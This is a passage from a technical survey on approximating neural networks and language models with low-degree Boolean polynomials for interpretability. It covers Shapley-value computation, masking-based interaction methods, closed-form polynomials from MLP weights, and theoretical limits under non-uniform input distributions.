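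For a single product $\chi_S$ the sum collapses. Let $m$ be the number of inputs in $S$ at which $x$ and $x^*$ differ. Changing any of these inputs flips the sign of the product, and no other input affects it. The $m$ inputs have identical roles, so they share the total change $\chi_S(x^*) - \chi_S(x)$ equally. Shapley values add up over the terms of a polynomial, which gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S) \cdot \operatorname{avg}_{x} \left[\frac{\chi_S(x^*) - \chi_S(x)}{m}\right],$$

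where background strings with $x_i = x^*_i$ contribute 0 to the average. Gorji and colleagues prove an equivalent formula by counting the cancellations in the exponential sum. Computing all $n$ values takes a number of operations proportional to $n$ times $k$ times the number of background strings.

For the majority of three bits, with $x^* = (+1, +1, +1)$ and the single background string $(-1, -1, -1)$, each linear term gives its own input a value of $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$. The cubic term subtracts $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ from each value. Each input therefore gets $\tfrac23$, and the three values add up to 2, the change in the majority from $-1$ to $+1$. The linear truncation alone would give each input 1, which is 50% too large.

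Gorji and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on two datasets, one of protein variants with 13 bits and one of settings for a graphics-processor program with 40. They also tested ensembles of decision trees with 80 and 236 bits. For trees no approximation is necessary. A tree that first looks up $x_i$ equals

$$\frac{1 + x_i}{2}\, t_1 + \frac{1 - x_i}{2}\, t_2,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are its two subtrees, and repeating this down to the leaves gives the exact expansion. A tree of depth $d$ has at most on the order of $4^d$ terms.

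To check the Shapley values, Gorji and colleagues ran a standard sampling method, KernelSHAP, until its values stopped changing. At good accuracy, their formula was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, an improved version of KernelSHAP. On the neural networks, it was more accurate than DeepLift, which needs access to the network's internal activations, and 10 to 100 times faster. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to output Shapley values, ran at similar speeds but was less accurate in three of the four comparisons. These speeds exclude the initial recovery of the polynomial, which usually takes the most computation, so the method is most useful when there are many predictions to explain.

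The evidence on neural networks is limited because the networks are small. A function of 13 bits has only 8,192 coefficients, so one could compute them all exactly from a full table of outputs. The 40-bit network is the only real test of sparse recovery on a neural network in this set.

The two stages also use different distributions. Gorji and colleagues measure the polynomial's $R^2$ on uniformly random strings, but the Shapley formula evaluates it on mixtures of $x^*$ and real background examples. An exact expansion is correct on every string, so this difference doesn't affect it. An approximate expansion may be accurate on uniformly random strings but inaccurate on those mixtures, so the comparison with converged Shapley values is a better test than $R^2$.

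### Polynomials over the masks of one input

A language model's input is text rather than a string of independent bits, but we can define a function on bits by fixing a text and removing parts of it. Let $x_i = +1$ if part $i$ is kept and $x_i = -1$ if a placeholder replaces it. The parts can be words, sentences or, for image inputs, regions. The output can be the model's score for a class or, for a model that writes text, the probability it assigns to its original answer. Since the function depends on the fixed text, each text has its own polynomial. The *mask distribution* determines which parts are kept at random. In their basic form, all the methods below use the uniform distribution, which keeps each part with probability 1/2.

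Ordinary regression works when the input has few parts. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* divides photographs into 16 regions, which gives 697 products of degree at most 3. Its main algorithm, Harmonica, evaluates the network on uniformly random masks and fits all the coefficients together, with a penalty on their absolute values that pushes small ones to zero.

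SPEX is for texts with hundreds of parts, which have too many products to list. Kang and colleagues assume that almost all coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones have degree at most about 5. They tested it on film reviews split into words, on questions about several Wikipedia articles split into sentences, and on paragraphs that require counting or arithmetic. They measured faithfulness as the $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks for each text. SPEX scored up to about 20% higher than methods that give each part a single number, and for short texts it was competitive with methods that list every interaction.

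In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest degree-3 interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another, GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time when given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is a plausible interpretation of one example, but the coefficient shows only that the four words jointly affect the answer.

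A pair coefficient also needs some care. Suppose a review's score is $+1$ when "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent, and $-1$ when only one of them is. The score is then the product $x_1 x_2$. When every part is present in the text and the comparison is with a text that has every part removed, the Shapley formula becomes

$$\phi_i = 2 \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \text{ odd}} \frac{\hat f(S)}{|S|}.$$

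Both words get a Shapley value of 0, even though removing either one reverses the score. Shapley values of single words contain no information about even-degree terms, so a fitted polynomial can show interactions that these values omit.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of model calls by also assuming that if a product has a large coefficient, so do the products obtained by leaving out one of its inputs. They tested this assumption, which they call hierarchy, on polynomials that SPEX had fitted with an $R^2$ above 0.9 for a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each product with one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of these smaller products also had coefficients among the largest.

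The choice of basis accounts for some of this hierarchy. Suppose an effect occurs only when all of $d$ words are present. Its expansion is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1 + x_i}{2} = 2^{-d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, d\}} \chi_S(x),$$

so every subset of the $d$ words gets the same coefficient. A model that uses words only in combination would therefore also produce a perfectly hierarchical Fourier expansion. The finding helps with fitting, but it isn't evidence that each word has an effect by itself.

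ProxySPEX draws uniform masks, runs the model on them, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they add one input at a time. The recursion for trees then gives the Fourier expansion of the fitted sum, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full tree model on the sentiment and captioning tasks.

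For a text with $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a review of 300 words. They report that ProxySPEX is as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It ran about three times faster on a small sentiment model and five times faster on a larger model of images and text. Its faithfulness was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear fit. The linear fit also stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, which suggests that interactions account for the difference. The trees did badly on an artificial function made of ten random products of five inputs each, without any of the smaller products.

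### Polynomials computed from the weights

If a network's inputs are Gaussian, its best polynomial approximation can be computed from its weights, without running the network on any samples. Belrose and Rigg (2025) do this for networks with one hidden layer in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. They assume Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the data. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it adds as few assumptions as possible. They want the polynomial to reflect the network and not peculiarities of its training set.

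Let the network have one output,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \sigma(y_i) + c, \qquad y_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i,$$

with activation function $\sigma$, and let the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$. We want the linear function $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$ with the smallest mean squared error. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero shows that the remaining error must have mean 0 and be uncorrelated with every input. Hence

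$$\beta = C^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \beta \cdot \mu.$$

This is ordinary linear regression and holds for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix. The Gaussian assumption makes the covariance with $f$ computable. By Stein's lemma,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \sigma(y_i)) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)]\; \mathrm{Cov}(x, y_i).$$

This holds because Gaussian inputs can each be split into a multiple of $y_i$ and a remainder independent of $y_i$. The remainder has zero covariance with $\sigma(y_i)$, and integration by parts gives $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \sigma(y_i)) = \mathrm{Var}(y_i)\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)]$.

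Since $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y_i) = C w_i$, the covariance matrix cancels, and

$$\beta = \sum_i a_i\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)]\, w_i.$$

The best linear approximation is therefore the same network with each activation function replaced by a line whose slope is the function's average slope. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so its average slope is the probability that it is active. If $y_i$ has mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, this probability is $\Phi(m_i/s_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The average slope is 1/2 for a neuron with mean 0 and about 0.02 for one whose mean is two standard deviations below zero. The data affect $\beta$ only through these probabilities.

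A quadratic approximation is a linear regression on the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. Belrose and Rigg derive the integrals for this case and for higher degrees. They also cover mixtures of Gaussians, with one component for each class of images. In a mixture, differences between the class means also contribute to the covariances, so the cancellation above no longer holds.

Belrose and Rigg test the method on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They compute the linear approximation for a mixture distribution that matches the mean and covariance of each digit class. The quadratic approximation required too much computation for this mixture, because 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and the covariance matrix of these terms has about 95 billion entries. That matrix is diagonal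 under a standard Gaussian, where inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratic for a standard Gaussian, then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear approximation became sharply less accurate between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one's accuracy stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network learned largely quadratic features in this period. The result is consistent with the view that training adds low-degree terms first. The 95% by itself is less surprising than it looks, because terms above degree 2 account for only about 3% of the variance in a random ReLU network with one hidden layer (see the Hermite calculation in the previous section).

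These scores were computed on samples from the mixture, not on real digits. Belrose and Rigg defend this choice by noting that people have difficulty telling these samples from real MNIST images.

In a second experiment, Belrose and Rigg did use the real test set. The linear approximation has ten outputs, so its coefficients pick out at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional input. They removed these directions from the test images one by one, strongest first. After four, the network's accuracy was below 50%, and after all ten it was no better than chance, although a person could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell almost exactly as the two approximations' accuracy did. This is good evidence that the network relies on these directions. The experiment doesn't measure how closely the quadratic approximation predicts the network's output on a real digit.

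The table lists the inputs on which each method fits and scores its polynomial.

| Method | Variables | Fitted on | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorji and colleagues | input bits | uniform bits, at chosen strings | uniform bits, and Shapley values with background data |
| *Trade-off*, Harmonica | masks of one input | uniform masks | masks near the input, up to all masks |
| Kang and colleagues | masks of one input | uniform masks, at chosen strings | uniform masks |
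| Butler and colleagues | masks of one input | uniform masks | random masks |
| Belrose and Rigg, linear | pixels | matched Gaussian mixture | the same mixture |
| Belrose and Rigg, quadratic | pixels | standard Gaussian, then matched mixture | the same mixture |

None of these methods fits its polynomial to the data distribution itself. The matched mixture comes closest, since it reproduces the average brightness of every pixel and the correlation of every pair of pixels within each class.

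### Low degree and number of terms

For 784 inputs, the number of possible terms grows quickly with the degree.

| Degree | Products of exactly that degree in 784 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 |
| 4 | about 15.6 billion |

Gorji and colleagues argue that neural networks have sparse expansions because they are close to low-degree functions, and a function of degree $d$ has at most on the order of $n^d$ terms. The mathematics is correct, but the bound allows 80 million terms at degree 3, so one has to check sparsity separately for each network.

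The best evidence for sparsity comes from masking. ProxySPEX needs only about 200 terms for reviews of 256 to 512 words, which have between 33,000 and 131,000 pairs of words. But those terms describe a single review, so each review needs its own polynomial. Even 200 interactions are hard to take in. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both call this a limitation and ask for better ways to display the results.

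A long polynomial can also be readable if its coefficients have some structure other than sparsity. The quadratic terms for one output of the MNIST network form a symmetric matrix $Q$ with 784 rows. By the spectral theorem,

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (v_j \cdot x)^2,$$

where each eigenvector $v_j$ has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as an image. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the others, a few pictures summarise some 300,000 coefficients. Belrose and Rigg show the top eigenvector for the digit 3, which starts as noise and comes to resemble a 3 during training. The resemblance was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network began to overfit. For cubic terms there is no equally simple decomposition, and computing them is infeasible at this size anyway.

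### Agreement at one input and agreement everywhere

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction usually want it to match the network on that input, and may also expect it to remain valid when they change the input a little. *Trade-off* proves that an interpretable explanation cannot do both in general. It calls an explanation *efficient* at an input if it gives exactly the network's output there, and an explanation method *consistent* if it gives the same function for every input. A single function that is efficient at every input equals the network everywhere, so it is as complicated as the network and therefore not interpretable.

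The paper illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to choose an insulin dose. The system recommends 4 units and attributes 1 unit to test result A, 1 to B and 2 to C. The doctor would then expect a patient with only A and B to need 2 units, but the system might recommend 3 and attribute 1.5 to each. Each explanation's attributions sum to the recommended dose for its own patient but give the wrong answer for the other.

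The majority function on three bits shows the same conflict if we read $+1$ as "kept" and $-1$ as "removed". Its Shapley values of 2/3 correspond to the linear function $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$. This function is exact when all three bits are kept or all are removed, and off by 2/3 on the other six strings, so its mean squared error is 1/3. The linear truncation $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/2$ has a smaller mean squared error, 1/4, but it is off by 1/2 on every string, including the input we wanted to explain.

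For language models, the gap can be much wider. Butler and colleagues cite the SPEX experiments as showing that explanations based on Shapley values can have an $R^2$ below 0 on random masks, meaning they predict the output worse than a constant does. Yet the same values add up exactly to the model's output on the original text.

The distribution used for fitting determines on which masks the polynomial agrees with the network. *Trade-off* states that the uniform distribution is only for analysis and algorithm design. It evaluates explanations under a separate distribution, which can follow the data or cover only masks close to the original input. With 16 image regions, 17 of the 65,536 masks remove at most one region. Uniform sampling draws one of these about once in 3,900 times, so it provides hardly any information about them for fitting the polynomial. In the ImageNet experiments, Harmonica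 had a lower error than every competing method only when the test included masks with more than one region removed.

This problem is worse for long texts. A uniform mask of a 300-word review almost always keeps between 120 and 180 words. The test masks never include the full review, so a high $R^2$ does not show that the polynomial is accurate on the text it is supposed to explain. The discussion of correlated inputs below covers whether a network's behaviour on half-deleted text is relevant at all.

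One remedy is to draw the masks near the original input, which lowers the error there but raises it elsewhere. Another is to divide the masks into groups around several anchor points and fit a polynomial to each group. With nine anchors, the error on ImageNet for masks that remove at most one region was 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, a standard method that gives each input one number. But the user then has nine polynomials, which may disagree. By the triangle inequality, the total error of the separate polynomials plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single polynomial. So if no single short polynomial fits the network well, several can fit it well only if they disagree with each other.

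### Uses that need only the function

Even an exact expansion doesn't show how the network computes its output. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to understand the network's algorithm, but many uses don't require that. For example, a Shapley value is defined by the function alone, so it can be computed exactly from an exact expansion. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and regard that as preparation for studying how a model computes with them. If three sentences out of 128 determine an answer, a researcher can start by tracing how the model processes those three.

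Butler and colleagues also applied these methods to parts of a network, using 96 attention heads from three neighbouring layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched heads off with 5,000 random masks and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history under each mask. They then fitted a polynomial to these accuracies and used it to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with a linear fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. In the deeper layers, interactions between heads made up a larger share of the Fourier weight, especially interactions within the same layer.

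In another application, the bits record which of 50,000 images were in the training set, and the output is how confidently the resulting network classifies one test image. The data came from 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. Negative interactions between images of the test image's class pointed to near-duplicates, where the second image adds little if the first is already in the training set. Someone removing redundant training data can use this result directly.

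The polynomial can show that two heads matter jointly, which is enough for pruning. But it has no terms for what information each head takes from the text and passes on, which a researcher needs to know to correct what the heads do.

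## How the approximation error changes when the inputs are not uniform

A polynomial's mean squared error is an average over inputs, so it changes with the input distribution even if the network and the polynomial stay the same. Most of the methods above fit and score their polynomials on uniform bits or uniform masks. Anyone who wants to use such a polynomial on real data therefore needs to know how large the error can become there.

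### Bounding the new error by the uniform error

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of the string $x$ under the new distribution. Every string has probability $2^{-n}$ under the uniform distribution, so the ratio of the two probabilities is $2^n \mu(x)$. If $R$ is the largest value of this ratio, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-p)^2] = \sum_x 2^{-n} \cdot 2^n\mu(x)\,(f(x)-p(x))^2 \;\le\; R \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}[(f-p)^2].$$

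This holds for any function $f$ and any polynomial $p$. Furst, Jackson and Smith used a version of it for nearly uniform distributions in *Improved Learning of AC0 Functions* (1991). If each string's probability differs from $2^{-n}$ by at most a fraction $\gamma$, the bound on the rate of wrong predictions grows by a factor of at most $1+\gamma$.

Real data are far from this case. For example, if the data are 60,000 distinct black-and-white images of 784 pixels, each with probability 1/60,000, the ratio is $2^{784}/60{,}000$, or about $2^{768}$. Guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.01 on these images would require an error below $2^{-774}$ under the uniform distribution. Even without its constant factor, Tal's bound for circuits of depth 2 or more gives a degree above 784 for such an error, which is useless because 784 is already the maximum degree. Using the average ratio over the images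 instead of the maximum would not help, because the ratio is the same for every image.

A finite sample exaggerates the ratio, since the underlying distribution covers many more than 60,000 images. But if that distribution has $H$ bits of entropy, some string has probability at least $2^{-H}$, so the ratio is at least $2^{n-H}$. Even with 400 bits of entropy, the ratio for these images would be at least $2^{384}$. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English has at most about 1.3 bits of entropy per character, compared with 4.75 for 27 equally likely symbols. For a passage of 100 characters, the ratio to uniformly random characters is then at least $2^{345}$.

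The ratio is also large for distributions that look almost uniform. If 784 independent bits are each true with probability 0.51, the ratio is $1.02^{784}$, or about 5.5 million. Low-degree approximation still works for such bits, so a large ratio doesn't show that the error is large. It shows only that a small error under the uniform distribution doesn't guarantee a small error under the other distribution.

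For the masks of a single input, the ratio can be smaller but still matters. Suppose an image is divided into 16 regions, and we give equal weight to the 17 masks that remove at most one region and ignore the rest. The ratio is then 3,855, so an error of 0.0001 under the uniform distribution guarantees only that the error on those 17 masks is at most 0.39.

### The AND of twenty bits under two distributions

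When the inputs are uniform, the constant $-1$ approximates the AND of 20 bits (where $+1$ means true and $-1$ means false) with a mean squared error of $4/2^{20}$, because it is wrong on only one of the $2^{20}$ strings.

Now let $\mu$ give probability 1/2 to the all-true string and divide the other half evenly among the 20 strings with exactly one false bit. The constant $-1$ is then wrong half the time, with a mean squared error of 2. The density ratio is largest at the all-true string, where it equals $2^{19}$. The bound is therefore $2^{19} \cdot 4/2^{20} = 2$, which equals the error.

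The linear polynomial

$$L(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_{20} - 19$$

has no error at all under $\mu$. It equals $20 - 19 = 1$ on the all-true string and $18 - 19 = -1$ on a string with one false bit. Under uniform inputs, however, the sum of the bits has mean 0 and variance 20, and AND is almost always $-1$. The mean squared error of $L$ is therefore about $20 + 18^2 = 344$.

So each polynomial approximates the values of AND well under one distribution and badly under the other. Despite its error of 344, $L$ has the right sign on all $2^{20}$ strings. Any string with a false bit has a sum of at most 18, so $L$ is negative there.

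Even with examples from the right distribution, the wrong fitting method can give a poor approximation. Suppose we run the low-degree algorithm of Linial and colleagues on examples from $\mu$, up to degree 1. The average of $f(x)$ is 0, and the average of $f(x)x_i$ is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{18}{20} = 0.05$ for every $i$. The algorithm outputs $0.05\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{20})$, which is 1 on the all-true string and 0.9 on strings with one false bit. Both values are positive, so its sign is wrong half the time. As Furst and colleagues explain, these averages are expected values under the sampling distribution, and the products are not orthogonal under that distribution. Ordinary least-squares regression on the same examples recovers $L$.

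A surrogate fitted to uniform inputs can be inaccurate on real data even when another low-degree polynomial would be accurate. Refitting it to inputs from the data distribution solves this problem, but cannot help if no low-degree polynomial is accurate on the data.

To find out which is the case, we have to test the re-fitted polynomial on new inputs, because a polynomial of modest degree can match any function on a finite sample. For $N$ distinct strings, degree $\log_2 N is enough. Suppose we go through the products in order of degree and keep each one that is not a linear combination of earlier ones on these strings. This leaves exactly $N$ products. If we keep a product of $k$ inputs, we keep all $2^k$ products of subsets of those inputs, because multiplying a linear relation for a smaller product by the missing inputs would give a relation for the larger one. Hence $2^k \le N$, so $k$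 is at most $\log_2 N$. For 60,000 images, degree 15 is enough to reproduce any labels, including random ones.

### Distributions under which every low-degree polynomial fails

For some functions and input distributions, re-fitting a low-degree polynomial cannot make its average error small. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the smallest number such that some polynomial of degree at most $k$ is within $\varepsilon_k$ of $f$ on every string. If $\varepsilon_k$ is large, there is a distribution under which every polynomial of degree at most $k$ has a large average error. *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing* (Bun and Thaler, 2023) derives this from the duality of linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints.

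Finding $\varepsilon_k$ is a linear program. The unknowns are the coefficients of $p$ and a number $\varepsilon$, and we minimise $\varepsilon$ subject to $-\varepsilon \le f(x) - p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every string $x$. Its dual program has one unknown $\psi(x)$ for every string:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_x \psi(x) f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x |\psi(x)| = 1, \quad \sum_x \psi(x) p(x) = 0 \text{ for all } p \text{ of degree at most } k.$$

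By the duality theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value, so some $\psi$ satisfies the constraints and has $\sum_x \psi(x) f(x) = \varepsilon_k$. Since the absolute values $|\psi(x)|$ sum to 1, we can use them as probabilities and set $\mu(x) = |\psi(x)|$. For every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu |f - p| \;\ge\; \sum_x \psi(x)\,(f(x) - p(x)) \;=\; \sum_x \psi(x) f(x) \;=\; \varepsilon_k.$$

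The mean squared error is at least the square of the mean absolute error, so every such polynomial has a mean squared error of at least $\varepsilon_k^2$ under $\mu$.

The linear polynomial $L/20$ is within 0.95 of the AND of 20 bits on every string. To show that no linear polynomial does better, let $\psi$ be $19/40$ on the all-true string, $-1/40$ on each string with one false bit, $1/40$ on the all-false string, and 0 on all other strings. The values of $\psi$ sum to $\tfrac{19 - 20 + 1}{40} = 0$, and its sum against any single bit is $\tfrac{19 - 18 - 1}{40} = 0$, so it satisfies the constraints for degree 1. Its sum against AND is $\tfrac{19 + 20 - 1}{40} = 0.95$.

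The resulting distribution is the same as the earlier one, where $L$ was exact, except that 2.5% of the probability has moved from the all-true string to the all-false string. This change raises the mean squared error of $L$ from 0 to about 36, because $L$ equals $-39$ on the all-false string. Re-fitting lowers the error only to 0.90, or an $R^2$ of about 0.1.

For each degree, the table gives the smallest possible worst-case error of a polynomial approximation to the AND of 20 bits, and the square of that error. Both fall as the degree increases. The square is the lowest mean squared error that any polynomial of that degree can have under the hardest distribution for that degree.

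| Degree | Smallest worst-case error | Mean squared error under the hardest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Under uniform inputs, by comparison, degree 0 already gives an error of 0.000004.

### The degree needed for AND and for majority

The *approximate degree* of a function is the smallest degree of a polynomial that is within 1/3 of the function on every input. Nisan and Szegedy proved in the 1990s that the approximate degree of the AND of $n$ bits grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Bun and Thaler give a short proof that it can't grow more slowly.

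Suppose $p$ is within 1/3 of AND on every string. Let $q(t)$ be the average of $p$ when the bits are drawn independently, each with mean $t$. A product of $j$ bits has average $t^j$, so $q$ is a polynomial in $t$ whose degree is at most that of $p$. At $t = 1$ every bit is true, so $q(1) \ge 2/3$. At $t = 1 - 4/n$ each bit is false with probability $2/n$. All the bits are then true with probability below 0.14, so $q$ is at most $-1/3$. Therefore $q$ rises by at least 1 over an interval of length $4/n$, and its slope is at least $n/4$ somewhere in that interval.

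The polynomial $q$ also stays between $-4/3$ and $4/3$ for all $t$ from $-1$ to 1. A. A. Markov proved that a polynomial of degree $d$ that stays between $-1$ and 1 on this interval has a slope of at most $d^2$ there. The slope of $q$ is therefore at most $\tfrac43 d^2$, so $\tfrac43 d^2 \ge n/4$ and $d \ge \sqrt{3n/16}$. For 784 bits, the degree must be at least 13.

By duality, there is a distribution on which polynomials of lower degree fail on average. *A Dual Polynomial for OR* (Špalek, 2008) constructs one explicitly for the OR function, which becomes the AND function used here when the roles of true and false are exchanged. In this distribution, the number of false bits is always 0, 2 or a perfect square. The all-true string has probability above 1/27, and the strings with $k^2$ false bits together have at most $8/k^2$ times the probability of the all-true string. Every polynomial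 of degree at most $\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor$ then has a mean absolute error of more than $2/27$, or about 0.07. Bun and Thaler space the squares further apart and obtain an error of at least 1/3 for degrees up to a smaller multiple of $\sqrt{n}$.

These distributions are concentrated near the all-true string, where AND changes value. A low-degree polynomial can't drop from $+1$ to $-1$ when one bit becomes false and then stay near $-1$ however many more bits become false.

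Majority, which a single neuron can compute, has an even higher approximate degree, of order $n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A linear polynomial approximates it fairly well under uniform inputs, but the high approximate degree implies that under some other distributions, even the best polynomial whose degree is some fixed fraction of $n$ has a large mean squared error.

### Circuits that have zero correlation with every low-degree polynomial

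The *threshold degree* of a function is the smallest degree of a polynomial whose sign matches the function on every string. It is 1 for both AND and majority. If it is larger than $k$, duality gives a stronger conclusion than before. There is then a $\psi$ that has the same sign as $f$ wherever it is nonzero and whose sum against every polynomial of degree at most $k$ is 0. With $\mu = |\psi|$ as before, $\psi(x) = \mu(x) f(x)$, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f p] = 0$ for every such polynomial. Expanding the square gives

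$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-p)^2] = 1 + \mathbb{E}_\mu[p^2] \ge 1.$$

The best polynomial of degree at most $k$ is the constant 0, and its $R^2$ is 0.

Some simple circuits have high threshold degree. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied an AND of $m$ ORs, each over its own block of inputs. If each block has at least $4m^2$ inputs, the circuit's threshold degree is at least $m$. Bun and Thaler present the argument as follows.

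1. Take a polynomial $p$ whose sign matches the circuit everywhere, and average it over all strings with $c_1$ true inputs in the first block, $c_2$ in the second, and so on. The result is a polynomial in these counts, of no higher degree than $p$. It is positive if every count is at least 1 and negative if some count is 0.
2. Replace the counts by $t^2, (t-2)^2, (t-4)^2, \dots, (t-2m+2)^2$. This at most doubles the degree and leaves a polynomial in the single variable $t$.
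3. Let $t$ run from 0 to $2m-1$. For even $t$ one of the counts is 0, so the polynomial is negative. For odd $t$ none is 0, so it is positive.
4. The polynomial changes sign $2m-1$ times and must have at least that degree. The degree of $p$ is at least half of this, and since it is a whole number, it is at least $m$.

With $m = 5$, the circuit has 500 inputs in five blocks of 100. Under uniform inputs, an OR of 100 bits is false with probability $2^{-100}$, so always predicting "true" gives a mean squared error of about $10^{-29}$. Under the distribution that duality provides, no polynomial of degree 4 or less correlates with the circuit's output.

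The threshold degree in this construction grows like $n^{1/3}$. Klivans and Servedio later proved that this is the largest possible for any polynomial-size OR of ANDs, up to a logarithmic factor. Deeper circuits can have higher threshold degree. In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* (2019), Sherstov and Wu constructed the depth-$d$ circuits mentioned earlier, whose threshold degree is about $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$, so the exponent approaches 1 as the depth grows. Bun and Thaler had already proved a lower bound close to $n$ for approximate degree in *A Nearly Optimal Lower Bound on the Approximate Degree of AC0* (2017).

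The circuit theorem covers all these circuits, so its restriction to uniform inputs is essential. A version for all distributions would be false.

### Agreement on most inputs

For every distribution and every AC0 circuit, there is still a polynomial of fairly low degree that equals the circuit's output exactly on almost all inputs drawn from that distribution. The construction uses random polynomials, and the AND function illustrates how it works.

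We pick a random subset of the inputs and form the factor "1 minus the number of false bits in the subset". This factor is 1 if all the bits are true, and 0 if the subset contains exactly one false bit. If the string has $m$ false bits and the subset includes each input with probability about $1/m$, the factor is 0 with constant probability. Since $m$ varies from string to string, we use inclusion probabilities $1, 1/2, 1/4, \dots, 1/n$, repeat with new subsets, and multiply all the factors together. For any given string, the product has the correct value (1 if all the bits are true, 0 otherwise) with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Its degree is of order $\log n \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the bound that *On the Probabilistic Degree of OR over the Reals* (2018) gives for the closely related OR function.

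The guarantee holds for each string separately, so it also holds on average over strings drawn from any distribution $\mu$. At least one choice of subsets does as well as the average, and it gives a single polynomial that is exactly right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ under $\mu$.

On the remaining inputs, the values can be very large, because many of the factors can be large. For a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$, *On Polynomial Approximations to AC0* (2016) gives a degree of at most $(\log s)^{O(d)} \log(1/\varepsilon)$, but its bound on the size of the values is exponential in an expression of the same form.

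The zero-correlation distributions force such values. Suppose $p$ equals $f$ on 99% of the inputs drawn from one of these distributions. Those inputs contribute 0.99 to the average of $fp$. Since the total is 0, $fp$ must average $-99$ on the other 1%, where $p$ therefore differs from $f$ by 100 on average. The mean squared error is then at least $0.01 \cdot 100^2 = 100$, while the constant 0 has an error of 1.

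A polynomial like this could predict labels, but it would be a poor explanation of the network's scores. It is also hard to find, because least-squares regression minimises squared error and would return the constant 0 instead. In 1991, Furst and colleagues knew that such polynomials exist for every distribution but had no efficient way to find them. They conjectured that orthogonalising the low-degree terms under the input distribution and then fitting them would work for "many natural distributions", but reported that Roman Smolensky had found a distribution for which it does not.

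### Whether real data resemble the hard distributions

One could object that these distributions are contrived, since each is found by solving an optimisation problem, the dual program, for one particular function, and real data are not collected that way.

The distribution that is hard for linear approximations can be fairly ordinary. Suppose a web form is valid only if all 20 fields are filled in. Of the submissions, 47.5% are complete, 50% lack exactly one field, with each field equally likely to be the missing one, and 2.5% are blank. This is the distribution derived above, under which no linear polynomial explains more than about 10% of the variance in validity. The data need not match these proportions exactly, because if a fraction $c$ of the data follows a hard distribution, the mean squared error on all the data is at least $c$ times the error on that distribution, regardless of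 the rest of the data.

The objection is stronger for higher degrees. On the web form, the number of completed fields takes only three values, so a quadratic polynomial is exact. Every polynomial of degree 10 would fail only if the distribution were balanced against all products of up to ten inputs at once. No theorem establishes whether real data come close to this for the functions that trained networks compute.

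More is known about how real data differ from Gaussian data, because researchers can make a Gaussian version of a dataset and compare a network's behaviour on the two. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise from them. They trained a standard architecture on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they measured how well it predicted the noise added to real test images and to samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.
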